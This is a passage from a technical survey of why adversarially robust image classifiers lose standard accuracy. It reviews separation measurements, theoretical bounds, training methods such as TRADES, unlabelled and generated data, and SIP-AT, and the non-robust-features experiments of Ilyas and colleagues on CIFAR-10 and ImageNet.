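A more direct approach is to check whether images from different classes are close enough for an attacker to confuse them. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) measured the ℓ∞ distance from each training and test image in four datasets to the nearest training image with a different label. If the smallest distance is more than twice the attacker's budget, no attacker can turn a training image and an image with a different label into the same picture.

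| Dataset | Budget | Twice the budget | Smallest distance, training to training | Smallest distance, test to training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.737 | 0.812 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.212 | 0.220 |
| SVHN (photographed house numbers) | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.094 | 0.110 |
| Restricted ImageNet (a few broad animal classes) | 0.005 | 0.01 | 0.180 | 0.224 |

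On CIFAR-10, the two closest training images from different classes differ by about 54 levels in at least one pixel value, and the attacker can change each value by at most eight. The ImageNet budget in the table is about a third of the 4/255 that RobustBench uses, but 4/255 would also be far below the measured distance. Yang and colleagues first had to set aside one SVHN picture that appeared twice with different labels and another that was very noisy, along with three pairs of duplicates and two noisy pictures from Restricted ImageNet.

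They then proved that if the classes themselves are this far apart, a perfectly accurate and robust classifier exists. It assigns each input to the class that contains the nearest possible image. Suppose any two images from different classes are at least 2r apart, and an attacker moves a cat image by less than r. The attacked image is then less than r from a cat image and, by the triangle inequality, more than r from every image in any other class, so the classifier still labels it "cat". From this proof and the measured distances, Yang and colleagues conclude that the trade-off is not intrinsic to image classification but results from current training methods.

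The proof is sound, but it assumes a minimum distance between all possible images of different classes. The measurements don't establish this because they cover only the images in the datasets. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this and reply that close pairs must at least be rare, since none appear in the test sets. They still expect both high accuracy and robustness to be possible on these datasets.

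The problem is worse than that reply implies when there are thousands of features. Suppose 50,000 inputs were drawn from the task of Tsipras and colleagues, with the numbers used above. Any two inputs would differ by random noise in 10,000 features, and the ℓ∞ distance between them would be the largest of those differences. A short calculation shows that the closest pair with different labels would almost certainly be more than 4 apart, over sixty times the budget of 0.06. By the test that Yang and colleagues applied to photographs, these classes would look very well separated. Yet no classifier for this task can have both 99% standard accuracy and more than 19% robust accuracy.

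Yang and colleagues object that the theorem of Tsipras and colleagues holds only for budgets of at least twice the parameter η, whereas real budgets are much smaller than the distances in the table. But η is the average shift of one weak feature, while the table gives distances between whole images, which include all their other differences. In the artificial task, η is 0.03 even though the images are more than 4 apart. To apply the theorem to photographs, one would have to know how strongly the useful signals shift between classes, which nearest-neighbour distances do not measure.

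The pairing method of Bhagoji and colleagues has the same limitation when applied to a finite dataset. Yang and colleagues mention calculations of this kind in which the lowest possible error under attack is zero at typical budgets. This happens whenever the images in the dataset are far enough apart, and it is weak evidence about new images.

The measurements do rule out the cruder explanation that robust models lose accuracy because many test images are within a few intensity levels per pixel of an image from another class.

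### From existence to a trained network

Even if the classes are well separated, standard training may not find the robust classifier. *When are Non-Parametric Methods Robust?* (2020) gives an example with a single feature and a gap between the two classes. A histogram classifier, which divides the line into bins and takes a vote in each, becomes perfectly accurate as the data grow but remains vulnerable to attack. This is because standard accuracy depends only on a classifier's predictions where natural inputs fall, and an attack can push an input into the empty space next to them. Nearest-neighbour classifiers avoid this problem under mild conditions because they also make sensible predictions in the gap.

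A network may also have to be very large to represent the robust classifier. *Why Robust Generalization in Deep Learning is Difficult* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2022) shows that when the classes are well separated, a network of moderate size can be made robust on all its training images. The number of weights it needs grows roughly as the number of images times the number of pixel values in each image. But in the worst case, low error on attacked *test* images requires a number of weights exponential in the number of pixel values, even if a linear classifier could separate the unaltered images.

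Images occupy only a small part of the space of all possible pixel values, which reduces the network size needed to classify them robustly. If k numbers are enough to describe the variation among images, a network whose size is exponential in k is sufficient. Li and colleagues prove that exponential growth in k is also necessary in the worst case. They conjecture that real models have low robust accuracy for this reason, and that the problem would persist with better training algorithms. However, their bounds concern the hardest distributions that meet the conditions, and photographs may be much easier.

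The width of the gap also affects how much data a robust classifier needs. According to *Sample Complexity of Adversarially Robust Linear Classification on Separated Data* (2020), the number of samples a linear classifier needs can grow with the number of features if the classes are only just far enough apart for the budget, but it does not have to if the gap is somewhat wider.

### How far the boundary moves

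The classifier of Yang and colleagues requires classes that never overlap. In *On the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Geometric Accuracy in Adversarial Training*, Morris, Murray and Stinson (October 2026) prove a theorem that covers overlapping classes. They compare the Bayes classifier with the classifier that has the lowest possible error under attack. Each divides the input space into two regions, one per class, and the theorem limits how far apart the two divisions can be.

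Their measure is the Hausdorff distance. For each point in one classifier's region, take the distance to the nearest point of the other's region, then do the same in the opposite direction. The Hausdorff distance is the largest value found. Within any bounded part of the space:

$$\text{distance} \le \begin{cases} C_0\sqrt{\varepsilon} & \text{if the Bayes boundary may have corners} \\ C_1\,\varepsilon & \text{if it is smooth} \end{cases}$$

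The constants C₀ and C₁ depend on the data and the norm but not on the budget.

The boundary moves because every input within ε of it is at risk. Adversarial training roughly minimises the standard error plus ε times the length of the boundary, so shortening the boundary can help even if it adds some errors. Cutting off the tip of a sharp corner at a scale r shortens the boundary by an amount proportional to r, which lowers the second term by about εr. It also raises the standard error by about r³, because the tip has an area of about r² and the two labels are almost equally likely there. The two effects balance when r is about √ε. A smooth boundary has no tip to cut off, and the best shift is proportional to ε. The paper uses calculations of this kind to argue that neither rate can be improved in general.

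This greatly improves on an earlier bound by two of the same researchers, which was proportional to ε raised to the power 1/(d + 2). A CIFAR image has d = 3,072 values, which makes that expression close to 1 for any realistic ε, so the old bound was useless for images.

The new theorem has demanding assumptions:

- There are two classes, and the classifier may divide the space in any way at all. A network of fixed size can't do this.
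- The classifier has exactly the lowest possible error under attack, which adversarial training does not guarantee.
- The probability of each class varies continuously from input to input, and every possible input has some probability under at least one class.
- Near the Bayes boundary, the difference between the two probabilities grows at least in proportion to the distance from it.

Together, the continuity and positivity assumptions imply that both labels are possible at the boundary, which leaves no empty gap between the classes. Photographs therefore can't satisfy these assumptions and also have the separation that Yang and colleagues rely on.

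The theorem doesn't contradict Tsipras and colleagues either, because their strong feature takes only two values, so their distribution isn't continuous in the required sense. Morris and colleagues say the earlier result is about linear classifiers, but its proof covers every classifier, including the unrestricted ones they study. The two results also treat the budget ε differently. Morris and colleagues keep the distribution fixed and ask what happens as ε becomes small. For larger budgets, their inequality holds only because they choose a constant larger than the width of the region, so it gives no information about those budgets.

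It is hard to say whether a budget of 8/255 is small. In the smooth case, the constant C₁ grows in proportion to the number of features. With 3,072 features, multiplying that number by the budget gives about 96, but two images can differ by at most 1 in the ℓ∞ norm. Unless the remaining factor is very small, the bound allows the boundary to move anywhere.

A second version of the theorem covers classifiers fitted to finite data. It requires both labels to have at least some minimum probability everywhere in the region, and enough samples to fill the space densely. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the number of samples must be at least (1/ε)^(3d/2) if the boundary has corners and slightly more than (1/ε)^(2d) if it is smooth. For CIFAR images at a budget of 8/255, the smaller of these numbers is about 10 to the power 6,900, while CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images. If images vary in far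 fewer than 3,072 ways, a version for lower-dimensional data might need far fewer samples, but this theorem requires data that fill the whole space.

Even with unlimited data, when the boundary moves, the extra standard errors come from the inputs it passes over. Their number depends on how common those inputs are and how lopsided their labels are. The distance between the boundaries therefore doesn't determine the loss of standard accuracy by itself, and a short move through a crowded region can add more errors than a long move through a region where almost no images occur.

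The normally distributed example above satisfies the assumptions of the infinite-data theorem, and its Bayes boundary is perfectly smooth, so the distance between the boundaries is at most proportional to the budget. The accuracy loss shrinks faster than proportionally, from eight points at a budget of 0.1 to one point at 0.05 and 0.02 points at 0.01. However, the theorem alone does not imply that the loss at 0.1 is eight points rather than twenty.

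These results show that a trade-off between standard and robust accuracy is possible but not inevitable. Whether it is inherent for photographs is an empirical question. It would be if the last few points of standard accuracy depended on non-robust features and the images contained no robust features that could predict the same labels. If the images do contain such features, larger networks, more data or better training methods should be able to recover the lost accuracy. Even then, as Tsipras and colleagues note, a standard model may rely on non-robust features because they are easier to learn, and adversarial training will then lower its accuracy until the network learns to use robust ones.

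## Training experiments that try to recover the lost accuracy

If a change in training raises a robust model's standard accuracy without lowering its robust accuracy, then robustness did not require losing that accuracy. A failed attempt is weaker evidence, because another change might have worked.

### More real images

Tsipras and colleagues trained standard and robust models on training sets of different sizes. With few images, the robust models had higher standard accuracy, most clearly on MNIST and less so on CIFAR-10 and Restricted ImageNet. As the training sets grew, this advantage shrank and then became a disadvantage. The researchers suggest that a small training set may not be enough to learn a good standard classifier, so attacked copies of the images work as data augmentation (training on altered versions of the same images). With more images, a standard model can learn which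 weak patterns predict the label, but adversarial training stops a robust model from using them.

In *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*, Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020) found that the loss of standard accuracy on CIFAR-10 was largest with small training sets and shrank as they added labelled images. They attributed the loss to finite data, and showed that even correctly labelled extra examples can make a model less accurate.

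Their simplest case is a linear model with three inputs. Suppose the output always equals the first input. The only training example has inputs (0, 0, 1) and therefore an output of 0. Many sets of weights fit it, and the training method returns the smallest, which are all zero. Now add a second correct example, with inputs (1, 1, 0) and output 1. The smallest weights that fit both examples are (0.5, 0.5, 0). The first weight is now closer to its true value of 1, but the second has moved away from its true value of 0. If the first input has a variance of 1 and the second a variance of 10, the average squared error on new inputs rises from 1 to 2.75. With enough varied examples, only the true weights would fit, and the problem would disappear.

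Attacked images are extra examples of this kind. The network has to fit both the originals and the attacked images, and the simplest function that does so may be wrong on other images.

These two mechanisms are compatible, and both could lower accuracy on photographs, but they lead to different predictions for very large training sets. More data cannot recover the lost accuracy in the artificial task of Tsipras and colleagues, because that accuracy depends on non-robust features. In the linear example, a perfectly accurate and robust rule exists, and a model would learn it with more data. CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images, too few to show which prediction is right.

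*The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models* (2020) connects the two results by varying the strength of the attack. More data eventually makes a robust model less accurate on new inputs if the attacker is strong, but always helps if the attacker is weak. Raghunathan and colleagues summarise the result for weak attackers as an accuracy gap to a standard model that first widens and then closes. Tsipras and colleagues may have observed the widening, and Raghunathan and colleagues the closing. However, the evidence for this pattern comes from simulated data, and the pattern doesn't explain why the two teams found different trends on the same dataset.

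### Unlabelled images

If too little data causes part of the loss, unlabelled images might help. Raghunathan and colleagues tested robust self-training, a method from earlier work. A standard model first predicts labels for a large set of unlabelled images, and a new model then trains adversarially on these images and the labelled ones. An earlier paper, *Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization* (2019), explains why the predicted labels can be good enough. In its example, a standard model needs only a few labels to do well on ordinary inputs, so it can label the rest.

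Raghunathan and colleagues prove that, for linear regression with unlimited unlabelled inputs, this method produces a model whose error on unperturbed inputs is no higher than the standard model's, and that attacks do not increase this error. The proof assumes that some linear rule is perfectly accurate and robust, which excludes tasks like the one Tsipras and colleagues constructed.

The CIFAR-10 experiments used 500,000 unlabelled images and a perturbation budget of 8/255. They combined self-training with ordinary adversarial training and, separately, with TRADES, the method with the penalty weight β.

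| Training method | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy (20-step attack) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 95.2% | 0.8% |
| Standard, with unlabelled images | 96.4% | 0.3% |
| Adversarial | 87.3% | 45.8% |
| Adversarial, with unlabelled images | 91.8% | 58.5% |
| TRADES | 84.0% | 55.4% |
| TRADES, with unlabelled images | 89.7% | 63.1% |

The unlabelled images also help the standard model, so the fair comparison is between models that both used them. Adversarial training lowers standard accuracy by 4.6 points when both models use the images, compared with 7.9 points when neither does, and the adversarially trained model's robust accuracy is almost 13 points higher with the images than without. AutoAttack would probably give lower robust accuracies for all the models. The figures for standard and adversarial training without the extra images are identical to those of Mądry and colleagues, so the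 models trained without the images may differ from the others in more than their data.

The unlabelled images came from 80 Million Tiny Images, the collection that CIFAR-10 itself comes from. Other unlabelled pictures might help less.

Raghunathan and colleagues also trained models to withstand rotations of up to 30 degrees combined with small shifts. This raised standard accuracy from 94.6% to 95.0%, and adding unlabelled images raised it to 95.8%. So training for robustness to worst-case changes does not always lower standard accuracy. Training against pixel attacks may have the opposite effect because those attacks can reverse an image's fine texture, which rotation preserves.

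### Generated images

A diffusion model creates images by starting from random noise and removing it step by step. Researchers had been training robust models on such images for some time. Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023), in *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, replaced the usual image generator with a newer one and kept almost the same training recipe. The table shows results for a WideResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-10. One epoch is 50,000 training images, real or generated.

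| Generated images | Epochs | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million, older generator | 800 | 87.33% | 60.73% |
| 1 million, newer generator | 800 | 91.43% | 63.96% |
| 20 million, newer generator | 2,400 | 92.44% | 67.31% |

With equal numbers of images and epochs, the newer generator raised standard accuracy by about four points and robust accuracy by about three. More accurate labels may explain some of the gain, because the newer generator makes each image for a requested class, while the earlier work had to guess each image's class afterwards.

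The CIFAR generator was trained only on the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, so the improvement required no new photographs. Wang, Pang and colleagues found that the generated images prevent robust overfitting, in which robust accuracy on test images falls late in training while the training loss keeps decreasing. A network trained on millions of different pictures has less opportunity to memorise particular ones. The generated images may also carry some information from standard models. For the sets of one million, a standard classifier scored five million generated pictures, and the researchers kept the top fifth in each class.

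Results on Tiny ImageNet, a set of small images from some of the ImageNet classes, suggest that real data still matters. Adversarial training without generated images gave 51.6% standard and 21.6% robust accuracy. Adding images from a generator trained only on Tiny ImageNet raised these to 53.6% and 23.4%. With a generator trained on all of ImageNet, they reached 65.2% and 31.3%. All three models trained for 400 epochs, so the additional real photographs used to train the second generator probably account for much of the difference.

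Classifiers can also learn from a diffusion model's internal responses, the numbers it computes while removing noise from an image. In *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, Huang, Chen and Lin (2026) add a term to the loss that pushes the classifier's internal response to an attacked image toward the diffusion model's response to the original image with a little noise added. They report higher standard and robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, both with and without generated images. The diffusion model's internal responses are already somewhat robust, but a simple classifier built on them still needs adversarial training to compete with robust models.

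### Changing the robust loss

TRADES, which Zhang, Yu and colleagues introduced in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (2019), starts by dividing the error under attack into two parts:

$$\text{robust error} = \text{standard error} + \text{boundary error}$$

The boundary error is the share of images that the model labels correctly but that an attacker can push across a decision boundary. Counting errors gives no gradient to train on, so TRADES uses a smooth substitute for each part:

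$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\Big[L(\theta,x,y) + \beta \max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} \mathrm{KL}\big(p_\theta(x)\,\big\|\,p_\theta(x+\delta)\big)\Big]$$

Here p_θ(x) is the model's list of class probabilities for image x, and the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much two such lists differ. The weight β sets how heavily the loss penalises a change in the probabilities relative to a wrong answer on the unaltered image. With β at zero this is standard training, while a very large β favours a model that gives every image almost the same probabilities. TRADES therefore lets developers choose a balance between standard and robust accuracy, but doesn't by itself remove the trade-off. In one comparison on ResNet-18, a small convolutional network, *Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry* (Wang and Liu, 2025) reports 82.9% standard and 46.7% robust accuracy for ordinary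 adversarial training, and 79.7% and 47.6% for TRADES.

The penalty applies even when the attack doesn't change the model's prediction. Suppose there are two classes and an attack lowers the probability of "cat" from 0.95 to 0.70. The model still predicts "cat", so the image adds nothing to the boundary error, but the KL term is about 0.2. With β at 6, that adds 1.2 to the loss, compared with 0.05 for the unaltered image.

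Pang, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition*, argue that the usual robust loss demands too much invariance because the true probability of each class can change gradually from one image to another, even within the budget. A model that predicted the true probabilities exactly would still be penalised for these changes, so training pushes it towards predictions that are too uniform. They propose comparing the model's prediction for an attacked image with the true probabilities for that image, not for the original. A model with the correct probabilities everywhere then minimises both the standard and the robust loss. Nobody knows the true probabilities, so in practice they replace the KL term with a distance such as squared error, for which they can bound the effect of using the original image's label.

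This removes a conflict between the two losses, but a perturbation within the budget may still change the most probable class. In the artificial task of Tsipras and colleagues, the Bayes classifier would satisfy the new definition perfectly and still have less than 1% robust accuracy.

The practical benefit of the new loss is unclear. On CIFAR-10, Pang and colleagues' WideResNet-28-10 reached 88.1% standard and 61.5% robust accuracy, slightly better than the older-generator model above, with half as many training epochs. On CIFAR-100, and on CIFAR-10 with an ℓ2 budget, their results were slightly worse on both measures than those of the team that trained the older-generator model. When Pang and others later trained on better generated images, they used TRADES instead of the new loss.

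### Letting the model's response vary

Wang and Liu also think that adversarial training enforces too much invariance. They compared a robust model's raw class scores before and after an attack, and found that the scores changed less when the attack succeeded than when it failed. They conclude that the model has learned to ignore perturbations too thoroughly on difficult images, and so cannot use them to place the decision boundary well. A simpler explanation is that these images were already close to the boundary, where a small change can alter the answer. The comparison alone cannot show which explanation is correct.

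Their method adds a term to the loss that favours a steady change in the scores along the path from the original image to the attacked one. If z(x) is the list of scores, the target is:

$$z(x+\alpha\delta) - z(x) = \alpha\,\big[z(x+\delta)-z(x)\big], \qquad 0\le\alpha\le 1$$

With α at its default of one half, the scores for the halfway image should be midway between those for the two ends. A model whose scores don't change at all also meets this condition, so the term discourages abrupt changes but does not require the model to respond to the perturbation. Any improvement is therefore only indirect evidence for the proposed explanation.

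Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Alignment*, extend the same target to every layer of the network. They first looked at training images that the model labels correctly but mislabels under an attack with a tenth of the usual budget. Weakening the attack on these images during training hardly affected the final robust accuracy, but could raise standard accuracy. Weakening it on the other images greatly reduced robustness. Their method therefore uses weaker attacks on the first group, which lies near the model's decision boundary. It also creates two altered versions of each image, attacks both and blends them. It then trains the model to give the blend a prediction midway between its predictions for the two unattacked versions.

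Each cell in the table gives standard and then robust accuracy, with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255.

| Network and dataset | Adversarial training | Wang and Liu | Robust Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 82.9% / 46.7% | 83.2% / 48.0% | 83.7% / 47.9% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 56.6% / 25.0% | 58.2% / 24.9% | 58.5% / 25.7% |
| ResNet-18, Tiny ImageNet | 46.3% / 17.1% | 47.7% / 17.8% | 46.8% / 17.9% |
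| WideResNet-28-10, CIFAR-10 | 87.5% / 51.0% | not tested | 87.5% / 51.8% |
| WideResNet-28-10, CIFAR-100 | 60.0% / 27.3% | not tested | 59.9% / 27.8% |

Most of the changes are small improvements, but on the larger network standard accuracy does not improve on either CIFAR dataset. Results also depend on the method being modified. Wang and Liu's largest gain in the ℓ∞ experiments was 3.2 points of standard accuracy, on Tiny ImageNet, when they added their term to a method that already encourages consistent predictions. When they added it to MART, which treats misclassified images differently, standard accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell by 2.5 points while robust accuracy rose by 0.3. If excessive invariance were the main cause of the accuracy loss, one would expect larger gains, unless the new loss terms correct it only partly.

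### Leaving important regions unattacked

Redgrave and Czajka (2025), in *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, let the attacker change only part of each training image. Their method, SIP-AT, uses a map that marks the pixels that matter for recognising the object. The method computes an ordinary attack, then sets the change to zero at every marked pixel. The model can therefore learn fragile patterns in the marked regions, such as fine feather markings, but has to become robust to changes elsewhere. During testing, the attacker may change every pixel.

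For photographs of 200 bird species, they used outlines of the birds drawn by people. They also computed maps automatically by marking the pixels to which an adversarially trained model was most sensitive. The table again gives standard accuracy, then robust accuracy at 8/255.

| Network and dataset | Standard training: standard accuracy | Adversarial training | SIP-AT, computed maps | SIP-AT, human maps |
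|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121, birds | 76.9% | 37.4% / 5.7% | 63.3% / 1.7% | 58.3% / 6.7% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 91.7% | 74.4% / 28.4% | 82.3% / 35.1% | not tested |
| WideResNet-34, CIFAR-10 | 93.6% | 83.9% / 45.5% | 86.1% / 36.5% | not tested |
| WideResNet-34, CIFAR-100 | 74.7% | 57.4% / 17.2% | 63.9% / 13.0% | not tested |

On the birds, human maps recovered more than half of the lost standard accuracy without reducing robust accuracy, though almost none of the models' correct answers stay correct under an attack of this size. At the much smaller budget of 1/255, robust accuracy rose from 30.8% to 49.2%. Redgrave and Czajka consider small budgets more important because people rarely notice changes that small, whereas participants in their survey detected changes of 8/255 more than 80% of the time.

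The recovery may not depend on knowing which regions matter. Friendly adversarial training, which uses attacks that only just cause an error, reached 60.7% standard and 7.8% robust accuracy on the same bird dataset and network. It beat SIP-AT with human maps on both. Conventional adversarial training at 8/255 may be too severe for this dataset, which has only about 30 training images per species.

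On CIFAR-10, SIP-AT's apparent gains in standard and robust accuracy for ResNet-18 are measured against an unusually weak baseline. Wang and Liu's ResNet-18, trained with ordinary adversarial training, has 82.9% standard and 46.7% robust accuracy, both higher than SIP-AT's. With the larger network, SIP-AT raises standard accuracy by 2.2 points but lowers robust accuracy by nine.

The bird experiment also shows why a model can regain accuracy without getting better at recognizing birds. Computed maps gave higher standard accuracy than human maps, but Redgrave and Czajka note that some of them mark objects outside the bird, such as a hummingbird feeder. A feeder can help a model guess the species without recognizing the bird itself. Some of the extra five points may have come from such shortcuts, although the two kinds of map also differ in how much of the bird they protect.

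### Adversarial images as an aid to standard accuracy

In *Adversarial Examples Improve Image Recognition* (2020), Xie, Tan and colleagues used adversarial images to make a standard model more accurate. Their method, AdvProp, raised the ImageNet accuracy of EfficientNet-B7, a strong convolutional network, by 0.7 points to 85.2%.

AdvProp trains on ordinary and attacked images together. Tsipras and colleagues had also mixed the two and still found that standard accuracy fell. AdvProp differs mainly in its batch normalisation, which rescales each signal inside a network using its mean and spread over a batch of images. Attacked images produce different means and spreads, so AdvProp normalises them separately. The network uses the same weights for both kinds of image otherwise, and it makes predictions using only the normalisation settings for ordinary images.

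The attacks were also small, and the only goal was standard accuracy. Raghunathan and colleagues point out that nobody had shown the resulting models were more robust. AdvProp is evidence that training on adversarial images can teach a network something useful about ordinary ones, and that how the network processes the two kinds of image matters. It doesn't show that a model can be robust at 8/255 without losing accuracy.

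### Combining a robust and a standard model

MixedNUTS, by Bai, Zhou and colleagues (2024), leaves both networks as they are and averages their class probabilities:

$$p_{\text{mix}}(x) = (1-\alpha)\,p_{\text{std}}(x) + \alpha\,p_{\text{rob}}(x), \qquad \tfrac12 < \alpha < 1$$

Before averaging, it transforms the robust model's scores so that the model becomes more confident where it was already fairly confident and less confident elsewhere. This helps because robust models tend to be more confident when they are right, even under attack, than when they are wrong.

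Suppose the robust model's weight, α, is 0.6. For an ordinary picture of a cat, the robust model gives "dog" a probability of 0.5 and "cat" 0.4, while the standard model gives "cat" 0.99. The mixture gives "cat" about 0.64, so the standard model corrects the mistake. For another cat picture, an attacker makes the standard model give "dog" a probability of 1, but the robust model still gives "cat" 0.85 and "dog" 0.10. The mixture then gives "cat" 0.51 and "dog" 0.46. In general, the standard model can overturn the robust model's answer only if the robust model's lead over the other class is less than (1 − α)/α, which is about 0.67 here.

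On CIFAR-100, this raised the standard accuracy of Wang, Pang and colleagues' largest model from 75.2% to 83.1%, while lowering robust accuracy only from 42.7% to 41.8%. The original model already misclassifies more than half of the test images under attack. On those images, the mixture can use the standard model's fragile signals without losing robust accuracy, because an attacker would have succeeded anyway.

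High standard and robust scores are therefore more compatible than they appear from the results of single networks. But the mixture does not show that the same features can provide both, because the standard network still relies on whatever non-robust features it learned, and the robust network has learned nothing new. An image that only the standard network gets right remains easy to attack. The mixture must also run two networks for every prediction.

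### How much accuracy has been recovered

The clearest estimate comes from the WideResNet-28-10, because several teams have trained it in different ways. The next table compares a standard version, the plain adversarially trained version from *Robust Alignment*, and the best version that Wang, Pang and colleagues trained with generated images.

| Dataset | Standard model | Plain robust model: standard / robust accuracy | With generated images: standard / robust accuracy | Share of the accuracy gap closed |
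|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 96.0% | 87.5% / 51.0% | 92.4% / 67.3% | 58% |
| CIFAR-100 | 80.75% | 60.0% / 27.3% | 72.6% / 38.8% | 61% |

Better training data has closed about three-fifths of the accuracy gap for this network while making it considerably more robust. The true share may be somewhat lower, because generated images might also improve the standard model, as unlabelled images did for Raghunathan and colleagues. The recovery could also be smaller on other images of the same classes if the generated images resemble the CIFAR test images unusually closely, as *Rethinking RobustBench* reports.

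The main drawback is the extra computation. The models trained with generated images ran for 1,600 to 2,400 epochs, while earlier robust models without them typically used 110 to 200. That means processing at least eight times as many training images, each of which requires its own attack. Someone also has to train the generator and produce millions of images.

One older method, interpolated adversarial training, may have recovered more accuracy without extra data. It also trains on blends of pairs of images. In Raghunathan and colleagues' comparison on CIFAR-10, it reached 93.6% standard and 45.1% robust accuracy, compared with 87.3% and 45.8% for ordinary adversarial training. That would restore about four-fifths of the lost standard accuracy while reducing robust accuracy by only 0.7 points. But the robust figure comes from a 20-step gradient attack, and AutoAttack might lower it considerably.

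## Experiments on the signals that standard classifiers use

Tsipras and colleagues suggested that models may beat people on some benchmarks by using brittle features that people ignore. If so, part of standard accuracy comes from these features, and a robust model that doesn't use them will score lower without being worse at recognising anything a person can see. A year later, four of the same researchers and two colleagues looked for such features in CIFAR-10 and Restricted ImageNet.

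### Useful and non-robust features

Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as any function that turns an image into a number, such as a measure of how furry the picture looks. They rescale every feature to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 over the data. With two classes labelled +1 and −1, a feature f is ρ-useful, for some positive ρ, if it agrees with the label on average:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[y\cdot f(x)\big]\ \ge\ \rho$$

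It is γ-robustly useful if it still agrees after the attacker has made the worst permitted change to every image:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\inf_{\delta\in\Delta(x)} y\cdot f(x+\delta)\Big]\ \ge\ \gamma$$

Δ(x) is the set of permitted changes, and inf is the lowest value the attacker can reach. A useful, non-robust feature has a ρ clearly above zero but fails the robust condition for every γ ≥ 0, which means the attacker can make it point to the wrong class on average.

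The artificial task from the theory section has one feature of each kind. Its strong feature matches the label 95% of the time and contradicts it the other 5%, so its usefulness is 0.90. An attacker with a budget of 0.06 can lower that only to 0.84. The average of the 10,000 weak features, once rescaled, has a usefulness of about 0.95, but the same attacker can lower it to −0.95.

Standard training rewards a feature only for how well it predicts the label. Ilyas and colleagues write that a tail or a pair of ears is no more natural to a classifier than any other equally predictive pattern.

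### Images rebuilt from a model's features

The second-to-last layer of a network outputs a list of numbers, which the last layer combines into class scores. Ilyas and colleagues treat these numbers as the features the model uses. They built a training set meant to contain only robust features as follows:

1. Train a robust model, here with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5.
2. Take a training image, say a cat, and record the robust model's list of numbers for it.
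3. Pick another training image at random, say a ship, and adjust its pixels by gradient descent until the robust model gives almost the same list for it as for the cat.
4. Label the result "cat".

Because the starting image is random, whatever remains of the ship should be unrelated to the label on average. The researchers then trained a new network on these images in the standard way, with no attacks. As a control, they rebuilt the images from the features of a standard model. The table shows results on the ordinary CIFAR-10 test set.

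| Training images | Training method | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy, ℓ2 0.25 | Robust accuracy, ℓ2 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Standard | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
| Original | Adversarial | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |
| Rebuilt from a robust model | Standard | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
| Rebuilt from a standard model | Standard | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0.0% |

Changing only the images was enough for standard training to produce a partly robust network. Vulnerability to attack therefore depends on the data as well as the training method. But the new network is far less robust than the model whose features were used to make its training images.

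It looks weaker still under other attacks. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) repeated the construction in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* and measured 18.9% robust accuracy under AutoAttack with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5. In one example with an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255, robust accuracy under AutoAttack was 12.4%. They conclude that robust features alone do not make a network reliably robust, though they found that the results depend heavily on data augmentation.

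The control is more relevant to the accuracy gap. An image rebuilt from a standard model's features tends to look to a person like the random starting image, so an image labeled "cat" may look like a ship. A network trained on these images still labels 87.7% of ordinary test images correctly.

### Images relabelled as another class

In the best-known experiment, outlined at the start, Ilyas and colleagues perturbed each training image until a standard model assigned it to a new class, then labeled it with that class. On CIFAR-10, they limited the perturbation to an ℓ2 norm of 0.5.

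In one version they chose the new class at random. In the other they moved every class to the next one on the list, so that all the birds became "cat" and all the cats became "deer". The researchers trained new networks on both sets and tested the networks on ordinary images with correct labels:

| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
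| Perturbed images, random new labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed images, systematic new labels | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10. The ImageNet scores are harder to interpret because the nine broad classes combine 203 original classes, 118 of which are dogs. Unless the researchers balanced the test set, a network could score well by recognising little besides dogs.

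The CIFAR-10 result indicates a real signal because the new network could recognise ordinary cats only if the perturbations contained patterns that also occur, presumably more faintly, in unaltered pictures of cats. Suppose the attack had only exploited a quirk of the first model, some pattern that makes it answer "cat" but is no more common in photographs of cats than in other photographs. The new network would have learned to link that pattern with "cat", but this would not have helped it on the test set.

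The systematic labels give stronger evidence, because a network could predict every training label from the visible objects alone, by learning to call birds "cat" and cats "deer". A network that did so would get almost every ordinary test image wrong. The trained network gave the true class for 43.7% of test images and the shifted class for only 16.2%, so it had learned more from the perturbations than from the visible objects.

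Ilyas and colleagues also made the perturbations with a robust model instead of a standard one. Small changes rarely alter a robust model's answer, so these perturbations should carry little non-robust signal. As expected, the network trained on the systematic labels got only 5.8% of ordinary test images right and gave the shifted class for 65.5%. The network trained on the random labels got 25.2% right.

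Years of tuning on the CIFAR-10 test set might also have favoured networks that happen to do well on it. On CIFAR-10.1, a test set that other researchers collected later, the network trained on random labels scored 55% and the one trained on systematic labels scored 44%.

### Objections to the relabelling experiment

In August 2019 the online journal *Distill* published six comments on the paper. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), the original team, replied to all of them in *Discussion and Author Responses*.

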